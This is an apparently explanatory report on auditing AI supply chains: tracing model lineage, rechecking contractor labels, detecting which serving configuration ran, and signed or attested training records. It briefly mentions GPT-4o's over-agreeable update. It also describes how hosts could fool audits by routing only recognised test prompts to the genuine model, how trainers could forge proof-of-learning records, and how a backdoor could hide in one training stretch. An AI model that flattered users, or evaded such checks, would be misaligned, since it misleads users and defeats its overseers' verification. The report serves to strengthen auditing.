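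Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool could make, so it gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. They cite a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied copying. Readers could make little of the number until they could compare it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

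No test of the weights can detect distillation, in which someone trains a separate model on another model's answers. The new model can reproduce the original's behaviour without copying any of its weights, so a contractor could distil a forbidden model and still pass the test.

Many tests also can't tell which of two related models came first. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its own weight-based score. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, get the direction from the training examples. For each task used in fine-tuning, they calculate the average change in log-probability from model $f$ to model $m$:

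$$\delta(f \to m) = \text{average of } \big(L_m - L_f\big) \text{ over the task's examples}$$

If $m$ is the direct child of $f$, the change should be large and positive for the one task $m$ learned and close to zero for the others. If $f$ is the child, the sign is reversed. The researchers calculate these changes for every pair and choose the family tree that fits them best. In trials on 25 small trees, they found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random guess in a tree of seven models.

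The method still misidentifies about a quarter of the parents, and it assumes that the investigator has every model in the family and knows all the tasks. A developer checking a contractor may have only the base model and the finished one. If the contractor trained on something undisclosed in between, the intermediate model will be missing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic proof of training, which would be more direct but depends on material that the contractor commits to or saves during training.

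### Who did the labelling

These tests can connect a model to its data, but they can't show who labelled the data. When the work passes through several subcontractors, any of them may translate or shorten the instructions. Each firm has its own invoices, but often only the online platform the annotators use has a record of individual labels.

Payments can sometimes rule out a claim. Osier promised that two experts would check each of 40,000 labels, or 80,000 checks in total. Suppose that Larkfield paid $12,000 for the batch and that a suitable expert costs at least $60 an hour. Even if Osier and its subcontractors made no profit, the money would buy at most 200 hours of work, or nine seconds per check. Larkfield would have good reason to doubt that two experts had read each request properly. A larger payment wouldn't prove that they had, because the firms in between might have kept most of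 the money.

Platform logs may show which account labelled each item, how long it took, and whether the second annotator could see the first one's answer. If hundreds of labels arrived two seconds apart, nobody read the requests carefully. But one annotator may use two accounts, or several people may share one, so an account can't be assumed to represent one person.

Human annotators may also have let an AI system do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and the style of their summaries that 33–46% had used a language model. In a second study that year, they and other colleagues estimated the share at about 30%, and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to copy and paste. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended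 Survey Responses* (2025) reported that 34% of participants recruited online admitted using AI to help answer open-ended questions.

All three studies examined written answers, so their rates may not apply to experts choosing between "harmful" and "harmless". AI use is also harder to detect in labels, because a single word has no style. Larkfield could run AI models from that time on the same requests and see whether they made the same mistakes as Osier. If Osier's mistakes matched the models' much more often than new human annotators' mistakes did, Osier's annotators probably used AI. A modest overlap would be weak evidence, since people and models may find the same requests difficult.

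### Checking the labels again

Larkfield can measure the quality of the labels without knowing who produced them. It draws a random sample of the requests and has new experts label them independently under the original instructions. The existing labels are hidden from these experts because people tend to accept an answer that is already in front of them. Another expert settles any disagreements.

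Suppose that Larkfield checks 300 labels in this way and finds nine errors, or 3%. Its rule is to accept the batch only if it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than 5%. The upper limit $u$ is the error rate at which a sample of 300 would contain nine or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{300}{k}u^k(1-u)^{300-k} = 0.05$$

This gives a limit of about 5.2%, so the batch narrowly fails. With eight errors, the limit would have been 4.8% and the batch would have passed. It would also have passed if Larkfield had planned to check 600 labels and found 18 errors, because the larger sample would have lowered the limit to 4.4% at the same 3% error rate.

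The overall error rate can be low even when the errors that matter most for safety are common. If only 15 of the 300 requests were about building weapons, and six of the nine errors were weapons requests that Osier had marked as harmless, the annotators missed 40% of the weapons requests. Fifteen requests are too few for a precise estimate, so Larkfield should sample more requests likely to be about weapons, including some that Osier marked as harmless, and calculate separate error rates. It should also have a few of the new labels checked, since some of the nine apparent errors may be mistakes by the new experts.

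A low error rate still wouldn't show that two experts checked each label. One expert who mislabels 3% of requests produces the same error rate as a first expert who mislabels 6% and a second who catches half of those mistakes. An AI model with no human review might do equally well. To tell these apart, Larkfield would need each annotator's labels, including those where they disagreed, but Osier's file has only one final label per request.

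The error rate doesn't show which instructions the annotators used either. Two versions may give the same answer for almost every request, so annotators using the wrong one could still score well. If Larkfield has kept the earlier versions, it can find the requests where they conflict and check which version Osier's labels match. A match would be some evidence of which rules Osier applied, though annotators who never received the instructions might have reached the same answers by common sense.

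## Establishing which configuration was deployed

Larkfield trained its weapons filter on Osier's labels, but the filter was run by a hosting firm whose staff could change the threshold at any time. If someone had set the threshold too high on 14 April, perfect labels would not have stopped the user from getting the instructions. The auditor therefore needs to know which configuration was running that day, but the control panel shows only the latest one.

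### What each layer does

A change to any layer of the configuration can alter the answers:

| Layer | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The host serves an older release | Different knowledge, abilities and refusals |
| Numerical precision | The host stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | Slightly different answers and more mistakes |
| Prompt template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) | New serving software puts a marker in the wrong place | The model continues the user's message or fails to call a tool |
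| System prompt | Someone adds a sentence about politics | The model brings up politics in unrelated conversations |
| Sampling settings | The host raises the temperature | More varied answers, including more unlikely ones |
| Tools | Someone connects a web browser | The model can act on outside systems |
| Safeguards | Someone raises a filter's threshold | More harmful requests get through |

Small configuration changes can affect safety. Cesarano and Monperrus note that lower precision can reduce accuracy on exact numerical reasoning and on decisions that were already close. A borderline refusal could be one of those decisions. They also note that AI systems have no equivalent of the lockfiles used in ordinary software, which list the exact version of every component so that an engineer can rebuild an old system.

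A model's name is a poor substitute for such a list. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* to argue that many safety findings are about a label instead of an identifiable system.

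They also tested OpenAI's most detailed identifier, a "fingerprint" code returned with each answer and meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they collected 11,600 codes for each of six model names, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. The name "gpt-4.1" returned 223 different codes. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o that developers treat as fixed, returned 37.

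OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, so many of these changes may have been hardware or software changes that barely affected the answers. A customer can't tell those changes from important ones. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that served the models, not to the models themselves.

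The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On Amazon's Bedrock platform the share peaked at 0.18%, so customers requesting the same model had different chances of a bad answer depending on where they bought access.

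The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made tokens probable that would normally be very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

The third bug was harder to find. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

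Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users got bad answers. Users' descriptions of specific failures helped because engineers could compare them with the dates of software changes. Anthropic traced the third fault to the compiler, the software that translates code for its chips, using the old patch and a short program that reproduced the bug.

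Even with its code and deployment history, Anthropic couldn't determine the full extent of the damage. It could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a dated public incident log, shows that it added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models only on 12 September. A customer investigating the faults would have had the log and the answers it had saved, but not the routing data.

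### An unauthorised prompt at xAI

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began adding claims about violence against white South Africans to answers on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the company's code review.

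Diagnosis was much easier here than at Anthropic because Grok's replies were public, so anyone could see the pattern and roughly when it started. The precise time in xAI's statement suggests that the company had a dated log of prompt changes, but it didn't publish the log or the altered wording, or say who was responsible. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

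xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. In July it blamed another failure, in which Grok had produced antisemitic remarks, partly on a sentence in the prompt that encouraged it to offend people. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found that this sentence did not appear anywhere in the published history. He attributed the gap to xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand. An auditor who had relied on that copy would have tested the wrong prompt.

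### Comparing a live service with a reference

Larkfield can check the current service by sending the same prompts to the host and to its own trusted copy of the system. Even identical copies often answer the same prompt differently, so Larkfield has to collect many answers from each and compare the distributions.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do:

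$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the reference, $z$ and $z'$ are two answers from the host, $k$ measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The $k$ that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose that two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two host answers at 11, and one answer from each at 10. Ignoring a scaling factor, the MMD is 12 + 11 − 2 × 10 = 3. If the two systems were identical, all three averages would be the same except for sampling error, and the MMD would be close to zero. The tester repeatedly draws both sets of answers from the reference and recalculates the MMD to find out how large it could be by chance alone.

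In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 short prompts from Wikipedia in five languages and about ten answers per prompt. Their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with reduced precision or a hidden watermark in their text. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. To allow for ordinary differences in precision, they flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published model. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all four from Perplexity. Some differed from the published model about as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

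A flag shows that the answers differ, but not which layer is responsible or whether the service is worse. On a coding benchmark, the MMD was only moderately related to differences in accuracy. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested. Together's services all passed, but so did those of Microsoft Azure and several other companies.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

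A host that wants to save money without getting caught might send only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. The MMD is a squared distance, so replacing 10% of the answers produces only 1% of the MMD that a full replacement would. Honest hosts also choose different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, and a tester who allows for this has to tolerate larger differences before raising an alarm.

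Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), who work at the company TokenRhythm, address both problems in *API-TAIL*. They look for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The tester runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model and calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. An answer that the claimed model wrote should usually score near zero.

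The tester first adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the batch's scores centre on zero, because an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers together. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3. In trials with 200 requests, the limit was five to eight such answers, depending on the model and type of request. The researchers had set these limits by simulating honest services under 16 to 19 configurations.

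The new test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest services. When researchers replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the new test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The older MMD test, with the same allowances for honest variation, detected none of the 10% substitutions. This comparison may favor the new test, since its inventors adapted the MMD test themselves and gave it only two answers per prompt. But the MMD test also failed to detect substitutions of up to 25% in a separate check with ten answers per prompt.

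The new method caught at most 7% of substitutions in long answers when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform. Its false alarms also depended on which settings the researchers had thought an honest provider might use. When they left out repetition penalties, the method flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits.

Other tests make different trade-offs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the host and checks where it ranks among many answers from a local reference model. If the two systems are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The test uses ordinary questions, so it is harder for a host to recognise. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and flagged none of 16 genuine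 services, although 16 clean results are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how much of a service's traffic comes from another model. Its estimate was 0.53 after a full change of model and 0.04 after a small change in temperature. Low sensitivity to small temperature changes is desirable in a test for fraud, but an auditor checking whether the host changed the temperature needs a different test.

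### Checks by the developer

Some developers now give outsiders a way to check the services that host their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, found that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across services. The company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents its public test as a way to choose a host by performance as well as cost and speed.

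The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and records which ones lead the model to call a tool. EvalScope's *K2 verifier*, the evaluation toolkit's version of the test, compares this record with one from Moonshot's own service and checks the format of each tool call. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a companion check that sends forbidden values for settings such as temperature, which a correctly configured host should reject.

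The test can expose faults in serving software even when the host has the right model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives a user's account of running Moonshot's model on vLLM, a popular program for running models. The user reports that Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool requests in response to 4,000 prompts, all in the correct format, but that the first results on vLLM were "shockingly different". Moonshot has since added maths and image-reading benchmarks with fixed sampling settings, as its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains.

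These checks measure whether the host reproduces Moonshot's results, so they provide little evidence about safeguards. They also can't detect a fault that Moonshot's own service shares. And because the prompts are public, a host could configure its system to handle only those prompts correctly.

If a host cooperates, inference verification can provide a more exact comparison. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier knows the seed that determines the model's random choices, so instead of comparing two distributions, it can check whether the reference would have chosen nearly the same tokens. This check wouldn't show whether a separate filter had examined the answer. Signed hardware attestation could cover more of the configuration, but the host would have to set it up in advance.

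### What outside tests miss

All of these tests are bad at finding rare problems. During the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, about two of every 250 independent requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and there was a 13% chance that none would. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. If a tester had sent all 250 requests in one conversation, probably either none or almost all of them would have gone to the wrong servers.

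The choice of prompts matters just as much. A host could switch off Larkfield's weapons filter and still pass a test built on Wikipedia passages, because those passages would not trigger the filter even if it were on. The test would have to include requests that the filter should block, in every language and by every route that matters to Larkfield.

A dishonest host could also treat the tester differently from other customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a host that recognises likely test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model, answering the rest with a cheaper one. Testers can make this harder by asking realistic questions from many accounts and locations, as Ristea and Mavroudis recommend. Answers saved by ordinary customers avoid much of this problem, because the host had no reason to think anyone would later audit them.

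### Working backwards from saved answers

Larkfield has some of those saved answers. Suppose it still has drafts of two system prompts, A and B, and wants to know which the host was using in mid-April. It can give its copy of the model each saved conversation, first with prompt A and then with prompt B. Each time, it calculates the token-by-token probability of the answer the user received, without generating a new one.

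If 50 saved answers each favour A by 0.1 natural-log units, the total is

$$\ln \mathrm{LR} = \sum_{i=1}^{50}\big[\ln P(y_i \mid x_i, A) - \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, B)\big] = 50 \times 0.1 = 5$$

where $x_i$ is everything the user and model had written before answer $y_i$. The likelihood ratio, LR, is $e^5$, or about 148. In other words, these answers are 148 times as probable under A as under B. If an old email had already made B look ten times as likely as A, the odds in favour of A would be about 15 to 1.

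Larkfield can compare sampling settings in the same way, and a single saved answer can sometimes rule one out. If a setting limits the model to its 20 most probable tokens, and the answer contains a token ranked 500th, that setting was almost certainly not in use. A token ranked 21st is weaker evidence, because small rounding differences between machines can change the ranking.

The figure of 148 is correct only if every answer adds new evidence. Suppose the 50 answers come from ten conversations of five answers each, and in each one the model repeats a phrase from its first answer. The first use may be evidence of prompt A, but the later ones may only show that the model was copying itself. If Larkfield scores each answer without the earlier messages, it counts the same clue five times. With only ten independent clues, the total is 1, and the ratio falls from 148 to about 2.7.

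Hosts can create the same problem by reusing stored answers for similar questions, since fifty copies of one answer provide no more evidence than one copy. A hidden influence on all the answers, such as a document that the host inserted but didn't save, would also make them less independent than they look.

Even if all 50 answers are independent, Larkfield may have left the true configuration out of its comparison. The host's staff changed the system prompt several times, so the deployed prompt may have been a third one, C, that nobody kept. If each answer favoured C over A by 0.2 units, the 50 answers would be about 22,000 times as probable under C as under A. Larkfield would see only the 148-to-1 result for A over B and might conclude that A was the deployed prompt.

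To guard against this, Larkfield can check whether A explains the saved answers well, not just better than B does. It generates many new sets of answers under A and calculates their $z$ scores, using the formula from *API-TAIL*. If the saved answers are more surprising than nearly all the new sets, Larkfield should reject A even though it fits better than B. A good fit would be reassuring, but it couldn't rule out a third prompt that produces similar answers when given these particular questions.

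Larkfield can combine all 50 answers only if the configuration stayed the same while the model wrote them. If just three date from 14 April, they provide only 0.3 units of evidence about that day, a ratio of about 1.35 to 1. The answers from the day before would help only if Larkfield had reason to believe that nobody had changed the prompt overnight.

Customers may also have saved the answers they found strange or alarming. Such a collection would be biased towards whichever configuration produces more of these answers, even if most users had a different one.

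### Was the filter on?

The weapons filter is easier to check in its current state. In October the auditor can send 200 different weapons questions through the public service. If the service blocks all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would let through no more than about 1.5% of similar questions sent by the same route.

However, the model might refuse these questions even with the filter off, so the auditor should look for the filter's own blocking message, or include some questions that the filter blocks but the model answers when Larkfield runs it without the filter. Otherwise the test shows that users can't easily get weapons instructions, which is useful, but it doesn't show that "the weapons filter is active".

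This result says almost nothing about 14 April, because the host might have switched the filter on after hearing about the incident.

The April conversation is more informative. Suppose Larkfield still has the version of the filter in use then, which scores each request and blocks it if the score reaches the threshold. The user's request scores 0.70. It got through, so either it bypassed the filter, the filter was off, or the threshold was above 0.70.

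If another saved conversation from that day contains a request that scores 0.75, followed by the filter's blocking message, the filter must have been on then, with a threshold no higher than 0.75. The simplest explanation is that the host kept the threshold between 0.70 and 0.75 all day, so the filter was on but too lenient. But if the service blocked that request at 9 a.m. and the user got the instructions at 3 p.m., someone could have switched the filter off in between.

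## Records signed when the work is done

The question about 14 April would have been easy to answer if the host had made a signed, dated entry each time someone changed the filter's threshold. Making an entry takes very little effort at the time, but one written six months later doesn't prove much. The same is true for evaluations and training runs.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a type of checksum, a short code computed from a file. A common type, SHA-256, is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Changing one letter produces a completely different code, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same code. Someone who wrote down a file's hash in January can check in October whether a file matches the original, but can't recover a lost file from its hash.

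A signer uses a private key to add a digital signature to a statement. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key and that nobody has changed the statement since. The signature doesn't show when the statement was signed, because the signer can write any date.

A transparency log supplies the date. Its operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without leaving evidence. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for such logs. The operator checks that a signed statement meets its rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which anyone can verify without contacting the operator. The statement can be encrypted, so a contractor could register a confidential test report without revealing it.

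Many logs combine the hashes of their entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that it contains a particular entry. If the operator alters an old entry, the final hash changes, and anyone who kept the earlier one can detect the change. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so users need to compare the hashes they receive.

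### One job, step by step

Suppose that Brack had used these tools in January for Larkfield's hacking test:

| Step | What Brack does | What an auditor can check in October |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the inputs | Computes hashes of the model, the 200 tasks and the scoring code | Whether Larkfield's saved model is the one in Brack's record |
| Record code and settings | Saves the harness version, prompts, tools, budget and network settings | How to recreate the test |
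| Run the test | Stores a transcript of each run | What the model did, if the transcripts survive |
| Hash the outputs | Computes hashes of the transcripts and the spreadsheet | Whether anyone has changed a result |
| Sign | Signs one statement containing the hashes and settings | Whether Brack's key signed it |
| Log | Registers the statement and sends Larkfield the receipt | Whether the statement existed in January |

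The log would not have prevented the deletion of the transcripts in May. Larkfield would have had only hashes of the deleted files unless it had also kept its own copy of the transcripts.

It also wouldn't have stopped Brack from registering only the best of several runs. Registering the inputs and settings before each run makes this harder, because an abandoned run leaves an entry with no result. But Brack could still do trial runs without registering them.

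Developers can do most of this with existing tools. in-toto is a framework for signed records of individual steps. Each record lists the hashes of the step's input and output files, so a checker can see whether the output of one step is the input of the next. Sigstore provides signing tools and a transparency log, Rekor.

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, software and services that make up a finished system, usually in CycloneDX or SPDX format. Larkfield's might list the weapons filter and Osier's dataset, each with its hash. An in-toto record would describe the training that turned the dataset into the filter, and a Sigstore signature would identify who signed that record.

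Cesarano and Monperrus object that in-toto suits ordinary software better than AI. It assumes that each product has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result. A model distilled from another has at least two parents, the other model and the set of questions, and its training can't be repeated exactly.

Nobody has settled what a bill of materials must contain. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) reports that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have suggested 48 fields but made none of them mandatory. Many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the fields for its origin will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to list such gaps as "known unknowns". A bill of materials also can't fully capture a system's state at a particular moment, as they acknowledge, so even a perfect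 one for Larkfield's service would not show whether the filter was on at 3 p.m. on 14 April.

### A platform that keeps the records itself

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that carries out most of these steps automatically. Users upload a dataset, a starting model and their settings, but they can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the files, signs an in-toto record and produces a bill of materials in CycloneDX. Because the platform signs the record, a dishonest user can't simply describe a different training run.

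Producing the records took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or 231. Hashing takes longer for larger files, but at an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second, even a terabyte would take about 17 minutes.

The platform is a prototype that supports only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. It signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole that key could forge records for every user. Connecting it to Sigstore and Rekor is future work. Vandendriessche and colleagues claim that it reliably detects changes to the recorded files. This should follow from how hashes work, but they support the claim mainly by analysing possible attacks and report no detection rates. The platform also doesn't check data quality, so it would accept a dataset that someone had poisoned before uploading it.

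Records are useful only if someone checks them before relying on the work. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate to check them. Claims about training, such as which data and code produced a model, come as in-toto statements signed through Sigstore. Claims about the release, such as its file format and the results of malware scans, come in a CycloneDX file. The gate then allows the model, blocks it or holds it for a person to examine.

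In Tan and colleagues' worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run hidden code when the model loads. The gate holds the model and lists what is missing. Tan and colleagues have published a design and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. The gate might hold so many harmless models that staff start approving them without checking.

### Rerunning part of the training

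A signed record of training doesn't prove that the training took place. A full rerun can't show whether it did, because even honest runs end with different weights. But if a checker starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same data in the same order, a few dozen steps give almost the same weights each time.

In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which data it used between them. A checker later reruns parts of the training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Researchers have since shown that a dishonest trainer can forge records that pass this check with less computation than honest training requires.

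Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, try to make cheating harder by fixing more of the record in advance. The trainer first posts a plan giving the data, the model's design and the training settings. After each pass through the data, the trainer posts one hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. Only then does a random draw decide which stretches the checker will rerun. For each one, the checker calculates

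$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}$$

where $w$ is the weights at the start of the stretch, $w'$ is the end weights that the trainer committed to, and $\hat{w}$ is the end weights that the checker obtained. An honest stretch gives a value near 0. If the trainer skipped the work and submitted the starting weights again as the end weights, $e$ is 1.

If a share $s$ of the run is fake and the checker reruns $k$ stretches, the probability that the run passes is at most

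$$(1-s)^k$$

A run that is 10% fake would pass a check of ten stretches up to 35% of the time, and a run that is half fake would pass about 0.1% of the time. In trials, 31% to 49% of the runs that were 10% fake passed. The formula suggests that checking 29 stretches would catch 95% of such runs.

The full method caught every run in which the researchers had corrupted the labels or tampered with the weight updates. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one of the three types of network and none for the other two. Its statistical test of figures the trainer reported during the run was almost useless against fabricated runs, because the forger had copied the figures from genuine training.

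Checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, because the checker had to do a complete training run to calibrate the tests. Rerunning the ten stretches took less than 1.5 seconds.

These results come from networks with at most 500,000 parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Nguyen and colleagues didn't implement the log or test forgers who design their records to pass a rerun. The protocol also doesn't require the stretches to join up into one run that ends with the delivered model, so a contractor could train one model honestly and deliver another. Requiring the hash at the end of each stretch to match the one at the start of the next, and the last hash to match the delivered model, would close this gap.

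A random draw is also poor at finding small changes. If a contractor had tampered with a single stretch to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), the draw would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of including that stretch.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Proof-of-learning requires the contractor to hand over checkpoints, which it may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the private numbers used in it. The contractor first commits to the weights, which means publishing a code that fixes them without disclosing them. It then produces a proof that the checker can verify much faster than it could repeat the computation.

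Producing such proofs for training is slow. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies them to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On one Nvidia A100 processor, proving a single training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At 249 seconds per example, proving one pass through Osier's 40,000 labels would take about 115 days, not counting the commitments.

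Akgül and colleagues report that their own proof of LoRA fine-tuning takes much less time, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, and that the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. But their preprint contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, and someone else should reproduce the figures before a developer relies on them.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving the finished model's performance instead of its training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. Because the auditor chooses last, the developer can't adapt the model to the test. For the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest size in any of these studies, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to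 check. By comparison, the paper cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a far smaller image-recognition network.

The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the model users reach may behave slightly differently. It also does not show who labelled the training data or whether the developer followed its stated procedure.

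### Hardware attestation

Another option is to run the work in a trusted execution environment, a hardware feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator and encrypts its memory. When the program starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how an auditor can combine a report from the main processor with one from the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of an AI model's calculations.

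Signing records as the work is done takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. In *EnclaveX* (2026), producing and checking the signed reports took about 1.2 seconds.

Training is harder to protect. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most available protected environments cover only the main processor, where full-scale training is often impractical. It proposes running the heavy calculations on an ordinary GPU and recomputing a random sample of them inside the protected environment. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, hardware attestation doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

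Evaluations are a more realistic use for now. *Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out a design in which the developer and the auditor load the model, the test questions and the scoring code into a protected environment. The environment runs the test and signs the result for a public register, while the model and the questions stay confidential. If Brack had worked this way, Larkfield would have independent evidence of exactly which scoring code produced the 62%.

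The signed measurement covers the software at launch. If staff at Larkfield's host later changed the filter's threshold in a control panel, the measurement would stay the same, so the program would have to record the change separately. The auditor also has to trust whoever guards the building, because manufacturers have given up some resistance to physical attacks for speed.

### From a valid signature to trustworthy work

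It is tempting to conclude that work is trustworthy because the contractor's signature on the record is valid. That conclusion depends on four further premises:

1. Nobody else controlled the contractor's key or the machines that produced the record.
2. The record is true.
3. The record covers everything that matters for safety.
4. The work it describes was good enough.

Checking the signature establishes none of them.

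Suppose Osier signs a statement that two experts checked each label and registers it on the day of delivery. The signature is valid, the hash matches the file, and the receipt confirms the date. If only one person looked at each label, the statement was false when Osier signed it, but it will still pass all these checks in ten years. A neutral platform that signs on the contractor's behalf would help only with facts it can observe. It could record which file went into training, but not how many people had read each request.

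An attacker can also take control of the signer's own systems. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised component to get into the release system of LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, a compromised release system can add malicious code and still issue valid signatures, because the legitimate system did produce the file. An outsider can sometimes detect this in ordinary software by rebuilding the program from its source code and finding that the hashes differ, but can't check a trained model this way.

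An accurate record can describe bad work. If Irregular had signed a record of the network settings for its hacking exercises, the record would have been true and the internet connection would still have been open. But investigators could have used the record to list every affected test, which they haven't been able to do from transcripts. It would have been valuable because making it wouldn't have required anyone to notice the mistake.

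A bill of materials written years later is the weakest case. In 2029 Osier could hash its copy of the dataset, fill in the names of its subcontractors from memory and sign the result. The hash would identify the file as it was in 2029, and the log would show that the statement was signed then, but neither would be evidence that the names were right. Automatic tools have the same problem. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe ALOHA, which compiles bills of materials for models on Hugging Face from their existing public descriptions. If a description contains errors or leaves out the training data, the bill of materials will have the same faults.

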